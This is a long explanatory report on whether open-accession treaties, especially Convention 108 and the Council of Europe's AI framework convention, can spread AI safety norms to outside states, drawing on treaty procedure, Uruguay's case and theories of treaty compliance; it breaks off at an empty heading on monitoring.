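# Whether open-accession treaties can spread AI safety norms beyond their founding members

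## What an open-accession treaty is

An open-accession treaty is an international agreement that lets states outside the founding group join later, either freely or by invitation. Governments use such treaties for subjects as different as wildlife and personal data. For artificial intelligence, the practical question is whether a state that had no part in writing a treaty could come to follow its rules because it can join later.

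In 2012, Uruguay was about to become the first non-European state to join the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, the *Convention for the Protection of Individuals with regard to Automatic Processing* (1981), known as Convention 108. Jörg Polakiewicz, who headed a human rights policy department at the Council of Europe, hoped that Uruguay would be "the first of many non-European countries" to join, MercoPress (2012) reported. On 5 September 2024, the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature a framework convention on artificial intelligence (the AI convention), written to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Like Convention 108, it has a clause that lets other states join. Outside states have been acceding to Convention 108 for more than a decade, but none has yet acceded to the AI convention, so any assessment of its prospects rests largely on comparison.

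### The Council of Europe

The Council of Europe was founded in 1949 and has 46 member states. It promotes democracy, human rights and the rule of law, and the European Court of Human Rights is part of it. The European Union is a separate body with 27 members, its own Court of Justice and the power to pass laws that apply directly in those countries. The two are easily confused, partly because all 27 EU members also belong to the Council of Europe and the EU's summit of national leaders is called the European Council.

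The Council of Europe cannot make laws as the EU does. According to its *About Treaties*, its conventions exist in law because states consent to them by signing and ratifying, and the great majority allow non-member states to join. A South American country, which cannot become a member of the EU, can therefore join a Council of Europe convention without joining the organisation. The Council of Europe's *More than just Europe* puts the number of these treaties at 230 and lists Burkina Faso and Tunisia among the countries that have signed the one on wildlife.

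According to the treaty glossary of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, a treaty may be open to accession by every other state or only by some, and if the text doesn't address accession, an outsider can join only if the negotiating states agree. Council of Europe conventions mostly admit outsiders by invitation. The Committee of Ministers, in which each member government has a seat, adopts the text of a new convention and later decides which outsiders to invite.

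### How Uruguay joined one treaty and signed another

Uruguay took a different route into each of the two conventions. Together, the routes cover most of the terms used in treaty-making.

Uruguay joined Convention 108 by accession, the step by which a state that has not signed a treaty agrees to be bound by it. Accession has the same legal effect as ratification, according to a leaflet from the Council of Europe's Treaty Office. On 6 July 2011 the ministers' deputies on the Committee of Ministers invited Uruguay to accede, after a favourable opinion from the convention's Consultative Committee, according to a 2012 European Commission decision on Uruguayan data protection. Uruguay's government approved the necessary bill on 29 September 2011, according to IAPP's *Uruguay discusses data protection landscape, upcoming conference* (2012). The last step was to deposit the instrument of accession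 with the Council of Europe's Secretary General. The Council of Europe's *Uruguay data protection* (2013) announced the accession on 12 April 2013, about 21 months after the invitation.

A treaty enters into force when it begins to have legal effect, first as a whole and then separately for each state that joins later. Convention 108 as a whole entered into force on 1 October 1985, after five member states had consented to it. For a state that joins later, it takes effect on the first day of the month after three full months have passed since the state deposited its instrument. Uruguay deposited its instrument in April 2013, so the convention took effect for it on 1 August. Uruguay then became the 45th party, a party being a state that has consented to a treaty and for which the treaty is in force.

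Uruguay could sign the AI convention without an invitation because it had helped to write the text. A January 2025 note from the Council of Europe (2025) lists eleven non-member states that took part in the drafting: Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay from Latin America, and Australia, Canada, the Holy See, Israel, Japan and the United States. These states may sign, as members may. Uruguay's ambassador to France signed in Strasbourg on 2 September 2025, making Uruguay the first Latin American signatory (Council of Europe, 2025).

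By signing a treaty, a state formally declares that it intends to join. Signature does not bind the state to the treaty's obligations. But as the Council of Europe's glossary of treaty terms explains, general treaty law requires the state not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose unless it has made clear that it will not become a party. A state consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, normally after a domestic vote. Uruguay, for example, ratified the 2018 protocol that modernises Convention 108. Its parliament had voted in favour by 27 May 2021, according to the Council of Europe's *The approval of the Additional Protocol to Convention 108* (2021). On 5 August, its embassy in France sent the instrument of ratification to the Secretary General, according to the Council of Europe's *Uruguay ratifies Convention 108+*.

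Uruguay has signed the AI convention but had not ratified it as of October 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). Ratifying would not make Uruguay a party straight away, because the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, before it enters into force. So far it has one, which the European Union deposited on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU has agreed to be bound but is not yet a party, because the convention is not in force.

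A declaration is a notice in which a state clarifies the meaning or scope it gives to a treaty. Declarations are often optional, but the AI convention requires each state to declare how it will deal with private companies, either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles, and Ukraine chose other measures. Overheid.nl lists no declaration from Uruguay, so Uruguay will have to make one when it ratifies.

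The two routes provide different evidence about whether rules spread. In 2013 Uruguay adopted rules that other governments had written three decades earlier, which is what an open-accession clause is for. In 2025 it signed the AI convention, which it had helped negotiate. Every other non-European signatory so far also took part in the negotiations, so these signatures are evidence of how widely the Council of Europe included other states in the talks. They cannot be evidence that the rules have spread to outsiders, because the convention will allow accession only once it enters into force.

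### The two conventions

Convention 108 covers the processing of personal data by computer and protects people whatever their nationality or place of residence. Organisations must obtain data fairly and lawfully, use it only for specified purposes, keep it accurate and relevant, and not hold it in identifiable form for longer than those purposes require. Individuals can find out what a file holds on them, have unlawful entries corrected or erased, and seek a remedy if the holder refuses. Article 4 requires each party to have the necessary measures in its domestic law by the day the convention takes effect for it, so a state must legislate before it joins or in the few months between deposit and entry into force. In return, other parties may not, as a rule, block data from flowing to it on privacy grounds alone. A 2001 protocol added requirements on supervisory authorities, the national bodies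 that enforce data protection law. The 2018 protocol updates the convention as Convention 108+, which needs 38 ratifications to take effect. A small group of states outside Europe has joined the original convention since Uruguay did.

The AI convention is younger and more general. The Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024, after negotiations that included the EU and 68 civil society and industry representatives as observers, according to the Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report. It covers AI systems from design to retirement when they have the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. As a framework convention, it sets broad principles and leaves states wide discretion in carrying them out. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces this form to a feasibility study of December 2020, which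 gave three reasons for it: detailed obligations might be premature, states would be more willing to commit themselves, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. General terms make joining easier, which could help the treaty spread, but they may also leave a new member with little to change. From the published drafts, Stoyanova concludes that negotiators gradually lowered the level of protection, notably by deciding to regulate private companies only indirectly. She argues, however, that abstract wording need not mean weak obligations, because states have to read the text together with human rights law.

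### What counts as an AI safety norm

People use "AI safety" to mean different things, and the answer to this report's question depends largely on which meaning is used. Here, "AI safety norms" covers two groups of rules.

The general duties, which apply to many kinds of AI systems, are to assess and reduce risk, test for reliability, keep systems under oversight, and give people a remedy when a system harms them. The AI convention has an article on each. Article 16 requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks throughout a system's life, with monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use and after significant changes. Article 8 calls for transparency and oversight suited to the context. Article 14 requires that people affected by a system can get enough information to contest a decision and can complain to a competent authority. Article 12,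 on reliability, is softer because states take measures "as appropriate", and these "could include" quality and security requirements.

The frontier rules are narrower and apply only to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They typically require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, protect it from theft, report serious incidents, and withhold it if the safeguards are inadequate. Governments had begun to write voluntary texts of this sort while the AI convention was under negotiation. The convention's explanatory report lists the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI among the instruments that negotiators took into account, and names the Bletchley Declaration, from the November 2023 AI Safety Summit, as an inspiration.

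Little of that reached the articles. The negotiators wrote the AI convention around human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it covers the general duties better than the frontier rules. No article singles out highly capable models or sets a capability threshold. The explanatory report states that the convention is not meant to regulate AI technologies as such, and Stoyanova notes that, unlike the EU's AI Act, it is not a product safety regime. The convention also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with rights. A developer would first discover that a new model is dangerous at this stage.

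However, the explanatory report, which is a guide to the treaty but not an authoritative interpretation of it, suggests that human oversight of decisions affecting rights should, where appropriate, involve built-in constraints that the system cannot override. Article 16 requires each party to consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban. The preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, so a later protocol could cover frontier models. A government could also choose to apply the existing convention to a model that could help build a weapon, on the grounds of the right to life, but another government could read the same article and do nothing.

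### The three tests

Whether open accession spreads AI safety norms breaks down into three tests, which can come out differently for the same treaty.

The **membership** test is whether outside states join, meaning states that neither belong to the founding group nor helped to draft the text. Polakiewicz's 2012 hope was about membership. This test is the easiest to apply because the organisation that keeps a treaty publishes every deposit with its date.

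It is hard to establish whether joining a treaty changes what states do, as Uruguay's case illustrates. According to IAPP, the country's own data protection regulator pushed for it to join Convention 108, so the kind of body that the 2001 protocol deals with existed before Uruguay joined the convention or the protocol. Uruguay had also met a demanding outside standard before it acceded. In its 2012 adequacy decision, the European Commission found that the country protected personal data well enough for data to flow there from the EU without further safeguards. When the states that join a treaty already comply with it, the treaty looks more effective than it is, which researchers call a selection effect.

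Comparing a state's conduct before and after accession can underestimate a treaty's effect, too. If a government rewrites its law to earn an invitation, the treaty has changed its conduct before it joins, and the comparison will miss that change. Membership might also keep a state from dropping good rules, but this constraint is weak because a party can leave Convention 108 on about six months' notice and the AI convention on about three.

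A treaty's reach depends on whether its members include the states that are home to the developers of the most capable AI or to the data centres where the models train and run. The United States has signed the AI convention but not ratified it. China took no part in the drafting and has not signed. Reach matters most for the frontier rules, because only a few governments have authority over the companies concerned, and thirty accessions by other countries would not bind those governments. It matters much less for the general duties. If a welfare office in Montevideo wrongly refuses someone a benefit on the advice of a foreign-built system, Uruguayan law can correct the decision.

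## What theories of treaties predict about joining and complying

Economists, political scientists and legal scholars disagree about why states join treaties and whether joining changes what they do. Economists usually begin with what states gain and lose. A state that follows a treaty's rules bears the burden of doing so, while other states may share the benefit whether or not they have joined.

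### Why states stay outside

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett argued that because no third party can enforce these agreements, they last only if they are self-enforcing. This means that no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. Barrett (1999) compared problems such as tuna fishing and ozone depletion to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players who each pursue their own interest end up with a poor result for the group.

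In a simplified example with invented numbers, ten identical states each decide whether to follow a rule. A state that follows it gives up 5.5 and brings a benefit of 1 to every state, including itself. If all ten follow the rule, each receives 10 and gives up 5.5, for a net gain of 4.5. But a state acting alone gives up 5.5 and gets back only 1, so without a treaty no state follows the rule and all of them get 0.

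Now suppose some of the states form a treaty, and its members do whatever is best for them as a group. Each time a member complies, every member gains 1. With five members, each act of compliance brings the group a gain of 5 and a loss of 5.5, so the members do not comply. With six, the gain is 6 and the loss is still 5.5, so they comply.

| Members complying | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
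|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 7 |
| 10 | 4.5 | – |

A group of six is stable. If one member leaves, the other five stop complying, and the state that left gets 0 instead of 0.5. A seventh state has no reason to join, because it gets 6 outside and would get 1.5 inside. Larger groups are unstable because a member can gain by leaving while the others keep complying. In a group of seven, that gain is 4.5.

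The six members produce a total gain of 27 for the ten states, compared with 45 if all ten complied. If there were a hundred states, the stable group would still have six members and would achieve only 6 percent of the possible gain. In Barrett's models, such treaties likewise achieve little when many countries are involved.

No state in the example would want to comply until it knew that five others would too. A threshold for entry into force, such as the 38 ratifications that Convention 108+ needs, can remove the risk of complying with too few others, because no state takes on obligations until enough others have consented.

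A treaty can attract more states by giving members a benefit that outsiders do not get. Suppose every complying member receives this benefit, g, without reducing what others get. A state that joins then gives up 5.5 and gets back 1 plus g. If g is greater than 4.5, a state gains by joining however many others have joined, so all ten join. With g at 5, for example, the seventh state gets 6.5 if it joins and 6 if it stays out.

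A small benefit can shrink the stable group. If g is 2, the group falls from six members to four, because four are enough to make compliance worthwhile and a fifth or sixth member can leave without causing the others to stop complying.

Penalties on outsiders work the same way as benefits for members. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that a climate treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance, possibly through trade restrictions. He warned that restrictions strong enough to work might lack credibility and legitimacy. Convention 108's protection for data flows between its parties is a modest benefit for members.

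The example assumes that all states share the benefit of compliance equally. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, similarly describes protection of the global climate and biodiversity as an international public good that states provide too little of when they act in their own interest. Frontier AI rules are somewhat like this, because people in many countries gain when one government stops the release of a dangerous model. The general duties fit less well. If a welfare office has to explain its decisions, for example, most of the benefit goes to people in that country, so their government has a reason to adopt the duty whatever other states do.

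The states that matter for frontier rules also differ from the rest. Suppose that one of the ten hosts the leading AI developers, so that complying costs it 20 and brings 4 to every state. Its compliance is worth 40 in total, twice the cost, but it will join only if g is greater than 16. If g were 5, the other nine states would join, but the one whose compliance matters most would not. The nine would gain 36 if it complied, so they could afford to pay it to join, but they would first have to agree on how to divide the payment.

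### What a high rate of compliance proves

By the mid-1990s several scholars had concluded that states generally comply with their treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, broadly accepted that states comply but not that enforcement is unimportant.

"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) uses an example about school orchestras to show why high compliance rates can mislead. A school board member wants to know whether cuts to music funding have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either district and concludes that rehearsals are unnecessary. But the orchestras that rehearse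 less may have chosen easier music. Governments also choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating rules they expect to break.

A treaty's depth is the equivalent of the music's difficulty. Downs and colleagues used the term to mean how far a treaty makes states change their conduct, compared with having no treaty. In the ten-state example, suppose that complying costs 0.9 instead of 5.5. Each state then gets back more than it spends, so all ten comply without a treaty. If they signed a treaty requiring the same conduct, it would have perfect compliance and zero depth.

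Deeper treaties need stronger punishments, because states gain more by cheating on them. Downs and colleagues worked out an example with two states that begin with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to lower them. To protect a cut of 5 percent, each state only has to threaten to suspend cooperation for two periods if the other cheats. Even a threat to end cooperation permanently cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

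They then looked for deep treaties that lacked enforcement and found few. SALT II, a nuclear arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts in the chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, came before states ratified it. Trade rules did become more demanding, but governments strengthened enforcement at the same time. The World Trade Organization authorises retaliation against a violator unless its members unanimously object.

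One exception was the START agreement, which cut American and Soviet nuclear warheads by about 40 percent without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues hesitated to credit the treaty with the cuts, because the Soviet political system collapsed at about the same time. They also acknowledged that their measure of depth relies on crude estimates of what states would have done without a treaty.

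The same article raises a problem for open accession, because one way to make a treaty deeper is to admit only states that will seldom need to break it. This may be why many demanding treaties have few members and why treaties with many members tend to be shallow. Downs and colleagues did not know whether states have to choose between tackling a problem aggressively and building a large membership. If they do, the terms that attract new members to an open treaty also reduce what their membership achieves.

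### When states fail without intending to

Downs and colleagues argued against what they called the managerial school, which treats non-compliance as a problem to manage rather than an offence to punish. Chayes and Chayes (1993) set out this position in *On Compliance*, arguing that states only infrequently break treaties on purpose. They cited a survey of two centuries of American foreign relations that found just forty interesting cases in which there was a serious question whether to honour an inconvenient commitment. They assumed that states generally comply and did not claim to have proved it. They thought no statistical test could settle the question, but found the assumption useful because it directed attention to the ordinary causes of failure.

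A state can fall short of a treaty without intending to, for at least three reasons. Treaty language is often ambiguous, so governments can disagree in good faith about what it requires. Some governments lack the money, staff or expertise to do what they promised. Economic and social changes also take time, so a state that is on course to comply may look like a violator.

The Montreal Protocol shows how a lack of capacity can prevent states from complying with a treaty. Four years after states signed it, only about half of the members had fully reported their consumption of the chemicals it covers. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not report without technical help. A data protection treaty makes similar demands, because a state can pass a law quickly but needs trained staff and a budget to run a supervisory authority.

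Chayes and Chayes also defended starting with shallow commitments. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer committed states only to cooperate on research, information and policy. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required a 50 percent cut in the main ozone-depleting chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out completely by the same date. A framework convention on AI could develop in the same way, with stricter protocols once governments agree about the dangers. However, growing scientific agreement about a specific harm drove the ozone negotiations.

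One part of the managerial argument applies poorly to states that join late. Chayes and Chayes expected states to comply partly because negotiation lets governments explore and sometimes redefine their interests and get them reflected in the text. A state that accedes later has to take the text as it stands. By this reasoning, Uruguay should feel more committed to the AI convention, which it helped negotiate, than to Convention 108, which it did not.

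Both schools can explain the history of oil pollution from tankers. From 1954 to 1978, international limits on discharges had little success, and ships released between three and thirty times the legal amount. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and almost all owners complied despite the expense. Downs and colleagues described the case as a favourite of the managerial school, which emphasises transparency, and an inspector can easily see whether a ship has the tanks. But port authorities could also detain a ship without the right certificate, at a cost of some $20,000 a day. Because the new rule was both easier to check and more expensive to break, the case doesn't show how much each change mattered.

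Fishing is better evidence against the managerial view. Developed states were often the main violators of weakly enforced fishing agreements, and according to Downs and colleagues they could have monitored their fleets if they had wanted to. In other cases the two views lead to the same policy. The Montreal Protocol's members agreed to pay much of the extra cost developing countries would face. In the ten-state example, aid of more than 4.5 for each complying state would bring in all ten, just as a membership benefit does. The managerial school would call such aid capacity building, and an economist would call it a payment to join.

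### How governments copy one another

Rules can also spread without a bargain, when earlier choices in other countries systematically affect a government's own decisions. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) called this diffusion in *Introduction*, which opens a set of studies on the spread of markets and democracy. Ten countries may pass similar laws because they all face the same problem, so a researcher has to rule out that explanation before concluding that diffusion occurred.

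Scholars have distinguished four routes by which policies spread between countries. Under coercion, a powerful state or organisation changes a weaker one's incentives, for instance by attaching conditions to a loan. Under competition, governments adopt a policy because their rivals for trade or investment have done so and they fear losing business. Under learning, a government changes its beliefs about a policy after seeing how it worked elsewhere. Under emulation, governments adopt a policy because they have come to see it as what a proper state does, or because countries they regard as peers have adopted it, even if they cannot tell whether it works.

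Each route should produce a different pattern of adoption. Coercion should affect mainly the countries that depend on the powerful actor. Competition should spread a policy among economic rivals, and learning should spread it after visible success. Emulation should follow cultural ties or membership in professional and advocacy networks. The routes can be hard to tell apart, as Simmons and colleagues admitted, because a weak country that copies a strong one may be under pressure or may simply admire it.

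One study looked at bilateral investment treaties, in which two states, usually one rich and one developing, protect each other's investors. Developing countries were much more likely to sign one when their closest competitors had done so. There was also some sign that countries learned from the treaties' results, since signatures became more common in years when the treaties were most strongly associated with new investment. Countries that used the International Monetary Fund's resources also signed more often, which may reflect pressure. Region, shared language and colonial history made no detectable difference. The effect of competition is unsurprising because these treaties promise investment, and the pattern may not hold for treaties on rights.

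For human rights, the evidence that Simmons and colleagues reviewed points towards emulation. Governments that Amnesty International criticises for abuses sign human rights treaties as other governments do. Many countries ratified International Labour Organization treaties on welfare, but ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries. Simmons and colleagues thought this might show the strength of new international norms rather than bad faith. Either way, counting ratifications would have greatly overstated the treaties' effect.

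The legal scholars Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks (2004), in *How to Influence States*, described a social process similar to emulation that they called acculturation, in which a state conforms to the expectations of a group it belongs to or wants to join. They distinguished it from coercion and from persuasion, in which a government becomes convinced that a rule is right. For example, a government might create a data protection authority because respected governments have one, without being convinced by the arguments for it.

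Goodman and Jinks argued that acculturation should change how states design treaties, including whether they make membership conditional, how precise they make obligations and how they enforce them. Acculturation is a reason to admit states that do not yet comply, because they can feel the group's expectations only once they interact with its members. This conflicts with the idea that excluding such states makes a treaty deeper.

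Governments may conform on paper and change nothing else, which sociologists call decoupling. Goodman and Jinks's *Incomplete Internalization and Compliance with Human Rights Law* (2008) acknowledged that research on acculturation had documented persistent decoupling. Acculturation could therefore bring open-accession treaties many new members and produce model laws without changing enforcement.

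### The "Strasbourg Effect"

Bygrave (2021), *The 'Strasbourg Effect' on data protection in light of the 'Brussels Effect'*, applied these ideas to data protection. The Brussels Effect is the spread of EU rules abroad because firms and governments want access to the EU market. Bygrave asked whether Convention 108+, the data protection treaty of the Strasbourg-based Council of Europe, could have a similar influence. He argued that its influence outside Europe will depend mainly on the Council of Europe's "ideational power tempered by processes of acculturation", or roughly its ability to spread its ideas, as modified by the pressure on states to conform to their peers. The EU's willingness to use its market power to encourage accession will matter less.

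Others emphasise the EU more. *The Modernized Convention on Personal Data Protection*, a paper that urges Canada to consider joining, suggests that the EU could use adequacy decisions to spread Convention 108+. It argues that joining the convention and enforcing its rules properly may well be enough to meet the standard of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law. Many countries might also find the convention easier to adopt than the GDPR. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank critical of EU regulation, reports that the EU encouraged countries seeking access to its market to adopt Convention 108 as a step towards GDPR-style rules. It cites this as an example of the EU exporting its rules, often without meaningful consultation.

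An adequacy decision is a benefit that the EU can attach to membership in Convention 108 from outside the treaty. If this benefit explains most accessions, the AI convention will need an equivalent to spread. If ideas and acculturation explain them, the AI convention could spread through the same kinds of meetings, advice and peer pressure.

Uruguay's case is inconclusive. The country already had its adequacy decision when it acceded, so it did not need to complete its accession to get the benefit. But it was invited to accede before the decision, and the government may have regarded the two as parts of one project.

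### Five predictions

These theories lead to predictions that accession records, national laws and the conduct of governments can confirm or contradict.

1. Outside states will join mainly where members get something that others do not, and where it is worth more than the cost of complying. Treaties on cybercrime and tax offer a useful comparison here. Barrett's model would be in trouble if many states joined a costly treaty that gave them nothing in particular.

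2. If Downs and colleagues are right, most states that accede will already have the required laws, and their conduct will change little afterwards. A fair test has to start from the laws in force before they sought an invitation.

3. On the managerial view, the members that fall short will mostly be those with small budgets and new institutions, and they will improve with money and advice. If wealthy members with experienced regulators break the rules just as often, calculation is the more likely explanation.

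4. Accessions driven by the EU market should come from countries that trade heavily with the EU, and should slow if the EU grants adequacy without requiring membership. Accessions driven by acculturation should cluster among states with close ties to existing members, whatever their trade, and enforcement may lag behind the law.

5. Governments that host the leading AI developers will avoid demanding frontier rules, or accept them only in a weakened form, unless other states offer them far more than an ordinary member would need. A treaty that many states had joined, including the United States and China, and that made both governments impose safety tests they would not otherwise have required, would be strong evidence against this prediction.

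## What the treaty texts allow and require of states that join later

In Barrett's model, any state that would gain from a treaty can join it. However, outsiders need an invitation even to the treaties that the Council of Europe's *Participation of Non-member States* describes as "open", and the existing parties decide whom to invite. The treaty texts also determine how much an invited state has to change to join.

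### How a state gets an invitation

Convention 108, Convention 108+ and the AI convention share most of the procedure for admitting outside states, which the Council of Europe set out for the AI convention in a January 2025 note. By custom, an outside state begins by sending the Secretary General a letter from its foreign minister or an authorised diplomat, though the Committee of Ministers may also invite a state that has not applied. The secretariat then consults all 46 member states, whether or not they are parties, and any parties from outside the organisation. A working group on legal co-operation examines the request before the Committee votes.

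An invitation needs a two-thirds majority on the Committee and the agreement of every party that has a seat there, so one party can keep an applicant out.

Since April 2013, invitations to join have lapsed after five years. Niger, for example, was invited to join the cybercrime convention in April 2020 and had until 23 April 2025 to do so, according to the Council of Europe's *Five years validity of an invitation to sign and ratify* (2024). On 17 December 2024, fifteen states held open invitations to the cybercrime convention, and none held one to Convention 108.

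An invited state then joins the same way Uruguay joined Convention 108, with the same three-month wait. Non-member states that join the AI convention must also help pay for its monitoring. The same applies to non-member states that have joined Convention 108 since April 2022. The Council of Europe's ordinary budget covers the member states' share.

### How the three accession clauses differ

| | Convention 108 (Article 23) | Convention 108+ (Article 27) | AI convention (Article 31) |
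|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get an invitation | Any non-member state | Any non-member state or international organisation | Non-member states that did not help draft the text |
| Whose agreement it needs | Parties with a seat on the Committee of Ministers | All parties | All parties |
| Expert opinion on the applicant's law | Not in the text, but standard practice since 2008 | Required | Not in the text |
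| Deadline for having the law in force | The day the treaty takes effect for the state | The day of accession | None stated |
| Reservations | None | None | One, for federal states |

The newer texts give non-European parties more power (second row). Under the original Convention 108, the secretariat consults Uruguay about an applicant, but Uruguay has no veto. Convention 108+ and the AI convention both require the unanimous agreement of all parties to admit a state. The EU, which has no vote on the Committee of Ministers, will therefore have a veto over accessions to the AI convention once it becomes a party.

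Each accession also adds a government that can refuse the next applicant. If the United States ratified the AI convention, China could join only with American consent. The preamble may be another obstacle, since it refers to extending co-operation to states "that share the same values".

An accession procedure can become stricter without a change to the treaty. Article 23 of Convention 108 does not mention an expert opinion. But according to a 2022 note by the Council of Europe, the ministers' deputies agreed in July 2008, 27 years after the convention opened for signature, to consult its committee of experts on every accession request. The AI convention's procedure could become stricter in the same way. Under any treaty, the Committee of Ministers can order a check of an applicant's domestic law if the subject makes it advisable and at least one member state asks. Such a check can easily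 take more than a year.

The eleven non-member states that negotiated the AI convention can sign and ratify it without any other government's agreement. The remaining 137 members of the United Nations, including China, India and Brazil, cannot be invited to join until the convention is in force.

Joining could take an outside state about three years. Suppose the last of the five necessary ratifications arrived on 10 January 2027, the convention entered into force on 1 May, and the state applied that day. If an expert check took a year and the state then took 21 months to accept its invitation, as Uruguay did with Convention 108, the convention would take effect for it in about the middle of 2030. Without the check, it would take effect a year earlier.

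### What Convention 108+ requires of a newcomer

A state that joins Convention 108 today must accept the 2018 protocol at the same time, although most existing parties joined under the older, less demanding text. The rule has applied since the protocol opened for signature in October 2018, but Argentina was an exception. It joined Convention 108 in February 2019 and did not ratify the protocol until April 2023, according to the Council of Europe's *Methodology for the First Round of Evaluation under Convention 108+*.

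Convention 108+ requires a state to have its data protection law in force by the time it accedes. Under Article 4, the state must also ensure the law's "effective application" and let a committee of the parties evaluate it. The committee will expect a comprehensive law that covers every sector, gives individuals rights over their data, regulates transfers abroad and sets up an independent supervisory authority. Under the Council of Europe's explanatory report, effectiveness depends partly on the supervisory authority's role and the remedies open to individuals.

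Professor Cécile de Terwangne (2021), in *Evaluation and review mechanism under Convention 108+*, described how the evaluation of a candidate would work, and the existing committee endorsed the design that November:

1. The candidate answers a questionnaire about its law and how it applies the law in practice.
2. A group of six experts studies the answers, asks further questions and visits the country if necessary.
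3. The group writes a confidential draft report, with recommendations if the candidate falls short.
4. The full committee adopts a report, which it publishes, and gives the Committee of Ministers its opinion.

The experts also use public sources, such as court decisions and information about the supervisory authority's resources. This should make it harder for a state to qualify with a law that nobody enforces. The committee can evaluate any state that asks, so a government can find out where it falls short before applying.

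Existing parties face reviews too. The secretariat has proposed a first round covering all 38 states whose ratifications bring Convention 108+ into force. The Council of Europe's *Convention 108+* requires a four-fifths majority for a finding and bars the state under review from voting. If the EU joins, the majority must also include most of the parties outside the EU, which would prevent EU members from making a finding about an African or Latin American party by themselves. After a finding, the committee can recommend measures to the state.

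Governments nominate the experts, who serve as individuals, and a substitute replaces anyone whose own country is under review. *NGO Involvement in the Evaluation and Follow-Up Mechanisms* (Greenleaf, 2019), written for three privacy organisations, argued that each review group should normally include someone from a non-governmental organisation, because civil society may be more critical than state bodies. It also called for public comments and for attention to democracy and the rule of law, since a weak political system can undermine an impressive data protection law. The 2021 design allows academics and lawyers to serve, but the parties still make the nominations.

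The new committee cannot start work until Convention 108+ takes effect. At first that required ratification by every party to Convention 108, but since 11 October 2023 it has required only 38 ratifications, according to the Council of Europe. By September 2024, 31 parties had ratified it. Until the total reaches 38, the older committee gives its opinion on applicants but does not have the new powers to review parties.

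If the evaluation works as designed, states will make most legal changes before they join. Those unwilling or unable to do so will stay out, which should keep standards high but limit membership.

### Which activities the AI convention covers

A party must apply the AI convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system. For all other companies, it declares under Article 3 whether it will apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change this choice at any time.

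According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, a party that chooses other measures does not necessarily need new legislation and can rely on administrative or even voluntary measures. A government could therefore meet its obligation with a code of conduct that developers are free to ignore, provided that it could plausibly argue that the code addresses the risks. The drafters expected countries that choose this option to develop their approach over time, but the text sets no deadline.

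The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly had always held that the convention should cover private companies. It welcomed the finished draft but regretted that the text did not cover public and private actors equally. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* described this difference as a potentially significant loophole.

The convention also has three exemptions:

- **National defence** is entirely outside its scope. The drafters took this wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's work. A later protocol on frontier models would probably have the same gap.

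- **National security** is a partial exemption. A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, even if a private company carries them out, but the activities must still comply with international law. Ordinary policing remains covered. So does a system with both security and civilian uses, as far as its civilian uses are concerned.

- **Research and development** loses its exemption once a developer makes the system available for use. The system's design and development should then in principle comply too.

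Article 25 partly makes up for the research exemption. It requires parties to exchange information, as appropriate, about AI risks that affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, including risks that emerge in research or in the private sector. A government that learned of a dangerous ability in an unreleased model might therefore have to warn the other parties. But the article binds only governments, and no provision expressly requires developers to tell their governments what they have found.

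### What a party to the AI convention has to do

Most articles require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures. The drafters chose this phrase so that a party could rely on its existing laws and institutions, and the explanatory report treats adopting and maintaining measures as equally sufficient. The measures can include legislation, court decisions, administrative guidance and agreements with industry.

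The Council of Europe's explanatory report suggests technical standards for the reliability duty in Article 12, along with schemes for checking whether developers meet them. It also recommends that developers treat safety and security as core requirements throughout a system's life. This is close to what many people mean by AI safety, but it appears as guidance on a soft article.

Article 16, on risk management, is firmer, but the measures it requires depend on the severity and likelihood of harm. A party can focus on certain categories of system and decide how much to expect of smaller companies. The explanatory report mentions that testing may involve giving independent auditors access to a system.

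A government can meet the duty to consider moratoria and bans without banning anything, as long as it considers the question seriously, because each party decides for itself which uses of AI are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The explanatory report reserves bans for unacceptable risks and recommends procedures for lifting them if the risks fall.

Article 14 covers only remedies that a party's international obligations already require. Its more specific requirements on documentation and information apply only to systems that could "significantly affect" human rights. Each party decides which systems meet that threshold.

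Article 26 requires at least one national body with the independence, expertise, powers and resources to oversee compliance. A party can give the job to an existing body, such as a data protection authority, or to a government department, as long as the people responsible are separate enough from the officials they oversee. By comparison, evaluators under Convention 108+ will examine the composition, legal status and activities of a separate supervisory authority.

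### How the parties will monitor one another

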